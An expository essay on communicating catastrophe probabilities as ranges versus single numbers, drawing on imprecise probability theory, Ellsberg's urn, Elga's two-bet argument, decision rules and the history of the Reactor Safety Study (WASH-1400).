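# Communicating the probability of a catastrophe: a range or a single number

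## What a probability range can stand for

Governments, scientific agencies and researchers publish estimates of how likely catastrophes such as pandemics, nuclear wars and asteroid impacts are. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 such claims about 13 kinds of hazard that could threaten humanity's survival. A point estimate is a single figure, such as "3%". A probability range gives a lower and an upper figure for the probability of one event, such as "1 to 10%". Some publishers prefer a word ("unlikely") or a scenario, and some decline to estimate at all. People who work on risk disagree about which form is best, partly because two people who both write "1 to 10%" may mean quite different things.

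For a car accident, a probability can rest on a long record of similar cases. Seth Baum points out in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the most severe catastrophes have no such record, because they have never happened. A figure for one of these expresses a credence: a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Philosophers often pin the number down with a bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. Someone has a credence of 3% in an asteroid impact if they think 3 pence is the fair price of a ticket that pays £1 should the impact happen, and would as happily sell the ticket as buy it. (Nobody could collect on a ticket about human extinction. There the bet only fixes what the number means.)

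### The event, the deadline and the conditions

Nobody can check a probability or compare it with another until its publisher defines the event, sets a deadline and states the conditions assumed. Asteroid warnings do this well. For example, the probabilities that NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) lists for Earth are all for the same asteroid hitting on 22 December 2032.

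The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) lists four influenza pandemics in the last 100 years, which implies roughly an 18% chance of at least one in any five years. But the agency scores a narrower event, a "reasonable worst case", which is a severe but plausible scenario used for planning, not a prediction. Half the population falls ill in that scenario, so its probability must be lower than 18%. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020) makes the general point that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one.

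Estimates of the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) are defined much more loosely. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "p(doom)", the nickname for these estimates, can refer to human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, depending on who is speaking. Definitions also change when figures are repeated. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the total risk of existential catastrophe, which includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, at one in six over the next hundred years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats the one in six as the probability of extinction by 2100, which is a narrower outcome with an earlier deadline.

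Probability estimates can also differ because the questions set different conditions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard talk gave a median of 50% before the talk and 70% after it for existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded". The median among AI researchers in a large 2023 survey was 5%, on a question without that condition. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the condition. Still, the 70% and 5% are answers to different questions, and it is a mistake to treat them as competing estimates of the same probability.

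### Ranges of probabilities and ranges of outcomes

An outcome range gives a lower and an upper value for a quantity, such as "1.5 to 4.5°C" of warming, not a range of probabilities. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, illustrates the difference with a weather forecast: "70% chance of rain" attaches a probability to one outcome, while "1–4 mm of rain" describes how much might fall. A forecaster can combine them by saying that 0–4 mm is very likely. The range is still in millimetres, and the probability applies to the whole range.

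A probability and a quantity are easy to confuse when both are percentages. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5–25% likelihood, assuming that up to 50% of the population has symptoms. The 5–25% is a probability range, but the 50% is the share of people who fall ill, which a hurried reader could mistake for a probability.

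### Chance and lack of knowledge

A probability can reflect chance, lack of knowledge, or both. Before a coin toss, the uncertainty is a matter of chance. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) give the example of a coin that has already landed but is hidden under someone's hand. The probability of heads is still one half, but only because we don't know the result. The uncertainty about asteroid 2024 YR4 was almost entirely of this second kind. Its path was nearly settled, yet NASA's estimate of the probability of impact went from 2.3% to 3.1% on 18 February 2025, to 1.5% a day later, and to 0.004% within days. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that new observations ruled out some of the possible orbits. For a while Earth remained within the shrinking range of possible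 paths, so a growing share of them ended in an impact. Further observations then moved the range away from Earth. Most catastrophe estimates involve both kinds of uncertainty. A pandemic, for example, depends on chance mutations and on facts about viruses that nobody has yet established. Research can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

### Five readings of "1 to 10%"

The publisher of a range may mean that the evidence doesn't support any single probability. In theories of imprecise probability, a rational person need not have an exact probability for each claim. These theories represent the person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, called a credal set. The credal interval for an event runs from the lowest to the highest probability that the set gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold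 an exact opinion. The members have no weights, so if "1 to 10%" is a credal interval, 5% is no better supported than 1%, and there is no best guess.

A forecaster who does have a best guess may use a range to summarize a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. The ends of the range are then percentiles, typically the 5th and the 95th, and the forecaster is 90% confident that the true probability lies between them. It is unclear what "true probability" means here, because after the deadline people can observe only whether the event happened, not whether its probability had been 4%.

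Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, took his answer from the statistician Bruno de Finetti: the spread describes how far the forecaster's figure would move on learning certain further facts. His example is a coin from a crooked gambler's basement. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the coin is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads then ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. To get one number, multiply each candidate probability by its weight and add the results:

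$$p^* = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.5$$

An ordinary coin also gives 0.5, with almost no spread around it, and Pearl would treat the two coins alike when betting on the next toss. Unlike a credal interval, a second-order distribution always yields a single number to use in a decision.

Pearl had to restrict which facts count toward the range. If a hidden bell rang only when a coin landed heads, hearing it would raise the probability of heads to 1, yet nobody thinks the bell makes "50%" a less reliable estimate for an ordinary coin. He therefore excluded consequences of the event and kept the conditions that bring it about and rival explanations of the existing evidence. So the width of a second-order range depends partly on which discoveries the forecaster had in mind, and publishers rarely specify them.

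The middle of such a range is also easy to get wrong. If 1% and 10% are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by multiples, the median is 3.2% and the mean is 4.0%, both lower than the midpoint of 5.5%.

"1 to 10%" may instead describe a spread among experts, with 1% the lowest estimate and 10% the highest. Each expert could hold a precise credence, and possibly none would endorse the range. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) contains both this kind of range and the percentile kind. In answer to a survey question, each of 241 language models gave a probability and a 90% interval around it. The researchers separately computed the spread of the 241 probabilities, the middle 90% of which ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Human AI researchers had given answers from 0% to 100% to the same question.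 A single figure can also hide a spread. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, some intelligence officers put the chance that he was there at 30 or 40%, and others at 80 or 90%. Van der Bles and colleagues recount that Barack Obama told the room it was "basically 50–50".

Then there is sensitivity to a modelling assumption. Suppose a disaster needs two safeguards to fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If a single cause always takes out both, it is 10%. An analyst who can't say which assumption holds may publish "1 to 10%", and the two ends are answers to two different "if" questions. Someone who learned how the safeguards depend on each other could replace the range with one number straight away. (Strictly, the bottom end is zero, because the failures might never coincide.)

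Finally, the range may be a reporting category with limits set before anyone assessed the risk in question. The UK register sorts every risk into one of five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. A pandemic scores 4 out of 5 because its estimate is in the 5–25% band, and estimates of 6% and 24% would both get that score. The width of the band therefore doesn't measure how sure the assessors are. UKHSA, which uses the same scale, reports its confidence separately, with arrows on a chart that span no bands, one band or two. The likelihood terms of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are also categories, and "very unlikely" means anything from 0 to 10%.

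Readers often have to guess which of these a published range stands for. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts the estimates of three AI company heads, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, at "about 10-25%". That could be the spread across the three or a range that one or more of them gave personally.

### Five forecasters, four summaries

Suppose five forecasters estimate the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date, and answer 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%. The estimates range from 0.5% to 20%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is about 2.5%. The ordinary average is 5.7%.

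An organisation that wants to publish one number must choose a summary such as the median or the average. On the UK scale, the median falls in the 1–5% band and the average in the 5–25% band. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths (probability times loss) is 20,000 using the median and 57,000 using the average.

Most of the difference comes from one person, whose 20% contributes 4 of the 5.7 percentage points in the average. If that forecaster had said 90%, the median would still be 2%, the geometric mean would be 3.4% and the average would be 19.7%. The average suits someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to have the right model of the danger, because it applies Pearl's weighting with a weight of one fifth for each. The median suits someone who suspects that the extreme answer is a mistake. The five numbers alone don't show which view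 is correct.

Averaging people's probabilities has its own defect, because the result can contradict something they all agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who agree that two events are independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities for both events happening are therefore 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18, about 28%. But their average probability for each event is 1/2, so if the events are independent, the probability of both should be 25%.

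The same gap appears in real surveys. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Both accurately summarize the same answers, but a journalist could write very different headlines from them.

### Where the positions part

Supporters of a range argue that evidence about unprecedented events is too limited to support a single number, and that readers should see how limited it is. Supporters of a single number argue that any decision implies a number anyway, and that the person who studied the question can choose it better than someone reading the summary. Others would publish neither, and instead give planners a scenario or a word such as "unlikely", or admit that there is no basis for an estimate.

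Much of the argument is about how readers respond to a published range. The camps disagree about how readers turn a range into a level of risk. Someone told "1 to 10%" might take it to mean 1%, something in the middle, or 10%. The camps also disagree about whether a range reduces trust in the publisher, whether it leads people to better or worse decisions, and what to make of a range that widens. If new research turns "2 to 5%" into "1 to 10%", a reader could conclude that the danger has grown, or only that the experts are less sure of its size. If the range describes a second-order distribution, the answer depends on whether the mean has risen. A change in reporting category, however, may mean only that someone has redrawn the bands.

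## The case for stating a range

Some probabilities may have no exact value to publish, as the economist John Maynard Keynes argued in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). He allowed exact numbers only in a special type of case, and thought that people can't always even rank two probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a modern example, the probability that the world's average surface temperature will have risen by more than 4°C by 2080. Someone who answered 75% would struggle to explain why it isn't 74.97%, or to say whether that much warming is more or less likely than at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of exactly 75%.

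Keynes noticed that equal probabilities can rest on very different amounts of evidence, which he called their weight. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way it provides "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and a second coin, which may be bent, has never been tossed. Many people would put the probability of heads at 50% for both. Supporters of ranges think that a published figure should show the difference in evidence.

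### Lower and upper probabilities

Modern theories do this with a credal set, the committee whose members each hold an exact opinion. The two ends of the credal interval are called the lower and the upper probability. For an event X and a set P with members p, they are:

$$\underline{P}(X)=\inf_{p\in P}p(X),\qquad \overline{P}(X)=\sup_{p\in P}p(X)$$

When a probability is stated as a range, the highest probability that an event will happen determines the lowest probability that it won't. If a catastrophe has a probability of 1 to 10%, the probability that it doesn't happen is 90 to 99%. The lower ends of these ranges, 1% and 90%, add up to only 91%. The philosopher Franz Huber treats the 9-point gap as a measure of how much the evidence leaves undecided. For a single-number credence, the gap is always zero.

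A range can also be interpreted through bets. Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at exactly 3% would consider 3p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it happens, so they will buy the ticket for less and sell it for more. In the statistician Peter Walley's theory, someone with a range of 1 to 10% buys below 1p, sells above 10p, and may decline to trade in between. Walley, whose 1991 book did much to make "imprecise probability" the standard name for the field, thought that when there is little information, even clever reasoning can't be expected to reveal one best answer.

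When new evidence arrives, each member of the committee updates separately by the ordinary rule of conditional probability, and the new set contains the results:

$$P(X\mid E)=\{\,p(X\mid E): p\in P,\ p(E)>0\,\}$$

A committee's range of probabilities can narrow as evidence comes in. For a coin that nobody has tossed, one member might start as if they had already seen 1 head in 10 tosses and another as if they had seen 9 in 10, so the range for heads is 10–90%. If the coin then lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, the first member has 51 heads in 110 and the second has 59 in 110, which narrows the range to 46–54%. But if the members start with every possible opinion from 0 to 100%, the range never narrows. Critics of ranges often point to this problem, called belief inertia.

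Two people can adopt a credal set for different reasons. The mathematician I. J. Good compared the mind to a black box that holds exact probabilities. Its owner can't inspect them, and so can report only inequalities. The philosopher Isaac Levi instead described someone who knows their own opinion and has concluded that an exact figure would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*). More careful questioning of the forecaster could narrow a range of Good's kind, but a range of Levi's kind should narrow only when somebody learns more about the danger.

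### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many sensible people act as though they had no single probability in mind. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and a winning bet pays £100.

| Bet | Winning colours | Winning marbles | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 30 | £33 |
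| II | Blue | 0 to 60 | £0 to £67 |
| III | Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | £33 to £100 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 60 | £67 |

Many people choose bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III, each time picking the bet whose chances they know. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, someone who maximizes expected payoff chooses I over II only if r is greater than b. They choose IV over III only if b + y is greater than r + y, which means b is greater than r. No single set of probabilities allows both choices.

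A credal set for Ellsberg's urn contains one member for every mixture of blue and yellow, so red has a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue has a range from 0 to 2/3. The midpoint for blue is also 1/3, so this is a clean case of ambiguity aversion, the preference for a known probability over an unknown one with the same midpoint. A person who compares the bets by their lowest expected payoffs will choose I (£33 against £0) and IV (£67 against £33), as Ellsberg's subjects tend to. The set also holds more information than the ranges people publish from it. Blue and yellow each have a range of 0 to 2/3, but in every member their probabilities add up to exactly 2/3, which a reader couldn't work out from the two ranges alone.

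The urn shows that some people's choices don't fit a single probability, but it is disputed whether those choices are reasonable. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suspect that people bring a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet on unknown odds has often arranged the odds in their own favour. Being wary of such bets is consistent with having exact probabilities. Some experiments have also found the pattern less often than its fame suggests. Even if the preference is reasonable, it supports Levi's kind of range and not Good's. As the philosopher Katie Steele pointed out, no exact probability inside the black box would justify both choices.

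### Joyce's argument from evidence

The philosopher James M. Joyce bases his case on the nature of the evidence rather than on what people choose. He calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence", a line that Elga quotes in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) before arguing against them.

1. A person's credences should match their evidence, and so be no more exact than it warrants.
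2. On many questions the evidence is sparse or unspecific. It excludes some probabilities without singling out one of those that remain.
3. To adopt just one of the remaining probabilities is to hold an opinion that the evidence doesn't support.

One argument for stating a range is that a rational person keeps every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude. For an unprecedented catastrophe, that set is likely to be wide.

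The first premise is disputed. William James held that people may believe what they like if it is consistent with the evidence, and probability theorists such as Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti took a similar view of credences. They would say that if the evidence permits anything from 1 to 10%, a credence of 4% is perfectly rational. That seems a good defence of a private opinion, but it is less help to an agency that publishes 4% for others to rely on. A colleague with the same evidence could just as rationally have published 2%, and the agency has given readers no reason to prefer one to the other.

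Miriam Schoenfield thinks the evidence always supports one exact credence, but that people have limited powers of calculation and needn't be able to find it. If she is right, Joyce is wrong about ideal reasoners, but a human forecaster who can't find the exact figure may still have good reason to publish a range.

The second premise is the crux, because there are methods for getting a single number out of very little evidence. The best known is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. It works for a coin, but it is much harder to apply to a case that Elga invented, in which a stranger pulls out of a bag a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. To find the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, one would have to decide which possibilities are equally probable,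 and it isn't obvious which those are.

Even with a well-defined quantity, the answer can depend on how someone describes it. The philosopher Jake Chandler makes the point with a quantity and its reciprocal, and a made-up disaster shows what is at stake. Suppose all an analyst knows is that the disaster strikes on average once every 10 to 100 years, so that its probability in any one year is between 10% and 1%. If the analyst treats all waiting times between 10 and 100 years as equally likely, the probability for next year is

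$$\frac{1}{90}\int_{10}^{100}\frac{dT}{T}=\frac{\ln 10}{90}\approx 2.6\%$$

If the analyst instead treats all annual probabilities between 1% and 10% as equally likely, the answer is 5.5%. The two descriptions contain the same information, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer either. Climate scientists face the same problem with ice in clouds. How long the ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to how fast it falls, so treating all values of one as equally likely favours some values of the other. A defender of single numbers can reply that an experienced analyst will usually know something that makes one description more natural. That is often true, but the objection applies only where the evidence is less sparse than the argument assumes.

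In some cases the evidence determines an exact range. An agency that gives each of two disasters a 10% probability, but doesn't know how they are related, can still calculate limits for the probability that at least one happens. The minimum is 10%, if the two always happen together, and the maximum is 20%, if they never do. To give a single figure, the agency would have to assume something it doesn't know about how the disasters are related.

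Believers in exact credences dispute the third premise. They say they can represent the difference between strong and weak evidence without a range by using resilience, meaning how little an estimate is expected to move with more evidence or thought. Under a standard rule that goes back to Laplace, seeing one more head moves the estimate for the well-tested coin from 50% to 50.5%, and the estimate for the untossed coin from 50% to 67%. So someone who holds 50% for both still has different opinions about the two coins. A forecaster could publish the number with a note on how firm it is. This answers the complaint that a single credence must hide the state of the evidence. It doesn't justify preferring to bet on the tested coin, since both bets still have the same expected payoff. How much that matters depends on one's view of Ellsberg's urn.

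The width of a range is also an unreliable measure of evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree, one saying that a coin favours heads and the other tails, a person has more evidence than before but may still have a wide range. In cases that philosophers call dilation, learning something can even turn an exact probability into a wide interval. The ends of a range are also exact numbers, so someone who asks why an estimate is 4% and not 5% can ask why a range stops at 10% and not 11%. The usual answer is that the range is a simplified model whose exact ends nobody should take too seriously. That is reasonable, but believers in exact credences say the same about their decimal places.

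Joyce faces another difficulty, since he has argued elsewhere that credences are rational because of their accuracy, or closeness to the truth. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, argue that he can't combine this view with his defence of ranges, because no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Under such a rule, people expect to score best by reporting their honest opinion. Weather forecasters have rules like this for single probabilities. Without one for ranges, it is hard to reward a forecaster for giving exactly the range they believe. Carr (2019) observes that philosophers have well-understood norms for how exact credences should fit together, respond to evidence and guide choices. People who adopt ranges have to rebuild many of these norms.

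### Deciding with a range

The case for stating a range most needs rebuilding where it links the range to action. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution certain to prevent it uses 3. If the probability is 1 to 10%, the expected loss from doing nothing is between 1 and 10 units. The two options break even at 3%, which falls within that range.

A point estimate makes the choice easy. At 2%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 2, so the precaution isn't worth buying, but at 5% it is. Both estimates are inside the range, and two analysts could reach them from the same studies. Their readers would get opposite advice, with no sign that a modest change in the estimate would reverse it. The two answers for the recurring disaster, 2.6% and 5.5%, would also lead to opposite decisions. A reader given "1 to 10%" can see that the evidence doesn't settle the matter,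 and can also see when the imprecision doesn't affect the decision. If the precaution cost 0.5, every member of the committee would buy it, and if it cost 12, none would.

For the awkward cases in between, there are three well-known rules.

Gamma-maximin is the worst-case rule, where gamma is the set of probabilities. The decision-maker finds the worst expected result of each option across that set and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. If doing nothing could have an expected cost of 10 and the precaution never costs more than 3, the decision-maker must buy the precaution under this rule.

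Under Levi's rule, E-admissibility, an option is permissible if at least one member of the committee thinks it is the best available. The member at 1% would do nothing and the member at 10% would buy the precaution, so either choice is permissible. Levi let people choose between permissible options by a further test, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome, which here would favour the precaution.

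Maximality, which Walley favoured, is more permissive still. It excludes an option only if a single alternative is better in expectation under every probability in the set. With two options it gives the same result as E-admissibility, but the two rules differ if we add a half measure that costs 2 and halves the probability of the catastrophe.

| Option | Expected cost at 1% | At 3% | At 10% | Gamma-maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
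|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 3 | 10 | No | Permitted | Permitted |
| Full precaution | 3 | 3 | 3 | Required | Permitted | Permitted |
| Half measure | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7 | No | No | Permitted |

The half measure beats the full precaution only if the probability is below 2%, and beats doing nothing only if it is above 4%. It is therefore never the best option, and E-admissibility excludes it. But the member who puts the probability at 1% prefers it to the full precaution, and the member who puts it at 10% prefers it to doing nothing. Since the members don't all prefer either alternative to the half measure, maximality allows it. I find it hard to say which result is more sensible.

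 Politicians often settle on compromises of this sort, and maximality at least gives them a way to defend one.

Each rule has a drawback. Under gamma-maximin, only the top of the range affects the decision. Someone with a range of 1 to 10% will pay up to 10 for the precaution, as will someone with a range of 9 to 10% or a point estimate of 10%. Someone who claims total ignorance, with a range of 0 to 100%, will pay up to 100. The rule isn't reliably cautious either. If the precaution might itself cause a disaster of the same size, with a probability of 0 to 20%, its worst expected cost is 23, and the rule requires doing nothing.

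To limit the influence of extreme probabilities, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed ranking the probabilities by reliability and dropping those below a threshold. In their example of three tennis matches, a spectator knows that the players are evenly matched in the first, knows nothing about either player in the second, and knows in the third that one is far better but not which. For the third match, probabilities near 0% and 100% are reliable, but 50% is not. If the figures above 2.5% in the catastrophe example came from one doubtful model, a decision-maker could drop them, and the worst-case rule would then favour doing nothing, though someone would still have to choose the threshold.

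The permissive rules avoid this dependence on the extremes, but often don't settle which option to choose. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that this leads to paralysis. Defenders reply that being undecided accurately reflects the situation and differs from being indifferent. A person who is indifferent between two options will switch for any small improvement, but a person whose range is 1 to 10% is still undecided if the price of the precaution drops from 3 to 2.9. Elga raises a harder objection, that a person who follows a permissive rule through a series of bets may pass up a certain gain. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an article in the journal of the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes an "ambiguity dilemma", in which representing ambiguity faithfully conflicts with deciding well. Joyce himself accepts that people may sometimes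 have to represent ambiguity less faithfully to decide well.

### False precision and the Reactor Safety Study

The practical case for ranges, which does not depend on this theory, starts from the worry that readers trust an exact figure more than its basis justifies. The standard example is an estimate of the risk of nuclear accidents.

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to calculate how likely a serious reactor accident was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the official Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which took three years and about four million dollars. It produced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

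No commercial reactor had ever suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. Almost 2,000 reactor-years of commercial and military operation suggested only that the probability was below about 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year. To estimate it more precisely, Rasmussen's team traced the chains of failures that could lead to a melt, estimated a probability for each step, and combined them. They arrived at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or a 1 in 200 chance per year of a melt at any of the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980.

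The study did include a range. Notes under the charts give the uncertainty in the probabilities as a factor of 5 either way, which for a core melt would mean between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000. But the executive summary answers the question "How likely is a core melt accident?" with 1 in 20,000 alone. It also gives a reactor accident that kills 1,000 people the same probability as a meteor strike that does.

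After complaints from Congress, the commission appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bands were too narrow. In their summary they called the bands "understated" and said they couldn't tell by how much, but in their list of findings they wrote "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, the difficulty of allowing for a single cause that disables several systems, and faulty statistics. They felt that the factor of 5 was too small but had no time to produce a replacement.

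One calculation shows what had gone wrong. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If failures are independent, all three fail once in a trillion tries. If one failure in a hundred brings down the others too, all three fail once in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two:

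$$\sqrt{10^{-12}\times 10^{-6}}=10^{-9}$$

The procedure gave a probability of one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". With data so poor, they thought it better to give up on a point estimate and "content oneself with bounds".

They accepted the use of numbers and thought the study's general method was sound. They defended the use of expert judgement, noting that betting odds on racehorses match the results remarkably well over time. They also warned that bounds are useless if they are too wide, and gave the independent-failure figure of one in a trillion as an example.

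In January 1979 the commission accepted the findings. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told Congress that the commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable and had withdrawn any endorsement of the executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The commission also told its staff not to compare the overall results with other risks without indicating the wide range of uncertainty.

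The nuclear industry disputed how much the study had understated its error bounds. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), the Electric Power Research Institute concluded that the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* puts the study's mean most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. If that is right, the reactors were safer than Rasmussen thought, but his range was still far too narrow. The width of a range is a separate claim about how uncertain the estimate is, and it can be wrong even when the estimate exaggerates the danger.

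The episode is better evidence against false precision than for imprecise probability. The study's error bars were percentiles of a second-order distribution, so someone who thinks credences should be exact could make all the same criticisms and ask for a wider distribution with a better mean. The episode also shows that a range does not help if its author is overconfident or if it appears only in the notes.

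On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the commission's statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The commission's staff had by then counted 659 reactor-years of experience with this general type of reactor, in the US and abroad. Over that many reactor-years, the chance of at least one core melt is about 3% using the study's central figure, 15% using the top of its range, and 48% using the limit of 1 in 1,000 that came from experience alone. One accident can't establish which figure was right, but this one would have surprised a reader of the wider range much less.

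## The case for stating one number

Some supporters of a single number think it is a mistake to believe a range at all, while others object only to publishing one. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1 to 10% may still decide that "4%" is more useful to readers.

### Elga's two bets

In the best-known argument against believing a range of probabilities, Elga imagines a person who will be offered two bets, one right after the other, on the same claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow."

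| Choice | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Accept only bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Accept both | win $5 | win $5 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |

The person knows that both offers are coming, will learn nothing about H in between, and cares only about money. Accepting both bets beats refusing both, whether it rains or not. Elga concludes that no rational person would refuse both. (Nobody has to accept both. Someone who is nearly sure of rain does better with bet B alone.)

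People with exact probabilities never refuse both. If x is the probability of H, the expected winnings are:

$$A:\; 15(1-x)-10x = 15-25x \qquad\qquad B:\; 15x-10(1-x)=25x-10$$

Bet A is worth taking if x is below 60%, and bet B if x is above 40%. Whatever x is, at least one of the bets is worth taking.

Now suppose the person has a range of 10 to 80% for H. The expected value of bet A then ranges from +$12.50 to −$5, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to +$10. Under a permissive rule such as E-admissibility, both bets are optional, so the person may refuse A, then refuse B, and end up with nothing when taking both would have guaranteed $5. Someone can design a similar pair of bets for any range.

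Governments could make the same mistake. Suppose a drainage scheme costs £10 million and saves £25 million if the next decade is wet, and a reservoir costs £10 million and saves £25 million if the decade is dry. Building both costs £20 million and saves £25 million either way. A government that puts the probability of a wet decade at 10 to 80% could call each scheme optional and build neither.

Even with exact probabilities, two departments can both reject their schemes if their probabilities differ. If the drainage department puts the chance of a wet decade at 30% and the reservoir department puts it at 70%, each expects its £10 million scheme to save only £7.5 million, so neither builds. If they use the same probability, whatever it is, at least one of the schemes is worth building. That is a reason to publish one number even if nobody's private belief is exact.

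Elga looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but doesn't reduce the range to an exact number. The simplest candidate is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. Under that rule, though, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45, and someone who thinks the evidence is too thin to justify an exact probability should also think it too thin to justify an exact price.

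A worse fault of the midpoint rule is that it can give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and each has a range of 10 to 80%. All three midpoints are 45%, so someone who follows the rule will pay 45p for a ticket on each candidate that pays £1 if that candidate wins. They will spend £1.35 on the three tickets and are certain to get back only £1.

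A person could instead narrow the range after each choice, so that refusing bet A commits them to a probability of at least 60% for H. Elga objects that this would change their opinion without any new evidence. For example, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

The remaining candidates are rules about plans or sequences, under which anyone who refuses A must then accept B. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. If Sally has refused A, accepting or refusing B has the same consequences for her as if nobody had offered her A. Elga sees no reason why she should be free to refuse B in one case but not the other. Some philosophers, such as David Gauthier, would reject this step because they think keeping to a plan can be rational in itself.

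### Replies to Elga

A few defenders of ranges, including Levi, have accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who refuses both sides of a similar bet, and wrote that he was sure cowards may be rational.

Most replies keep Elga's verdict and deny that ranges conflict with it. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, considers a person who thinks ahead and follows gamma-maximin, the worst-case rule. With a range of 10 to 80%, the reasoning starts from the second bet:

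1. If the person has already accepted A, accepting B guarantees $5. Refusing B leaves them with A alone, whose lowest expected value is −$5. They will accept B.
2. If they have refused A, the lowest expected value of B is −$7.50, against $0 for refusing. They will refuse B.
3. So when the offer of A arrives, they are really choosing between $5 and nothing. They accept A, and then B.

Chandler proves that this works for any range, provided that the person remembers the first choice, knows their own mind, and is sure that they will stay rational and keep the same opinion about H. He also proves that two permissive rules, E-admissibility and maximality, still allow a person to refuse both bets under these conditions, so people who follow either rule can't use this reply.

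Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his argument does not refute the worst-case rule. He added that people who follow this rule must sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

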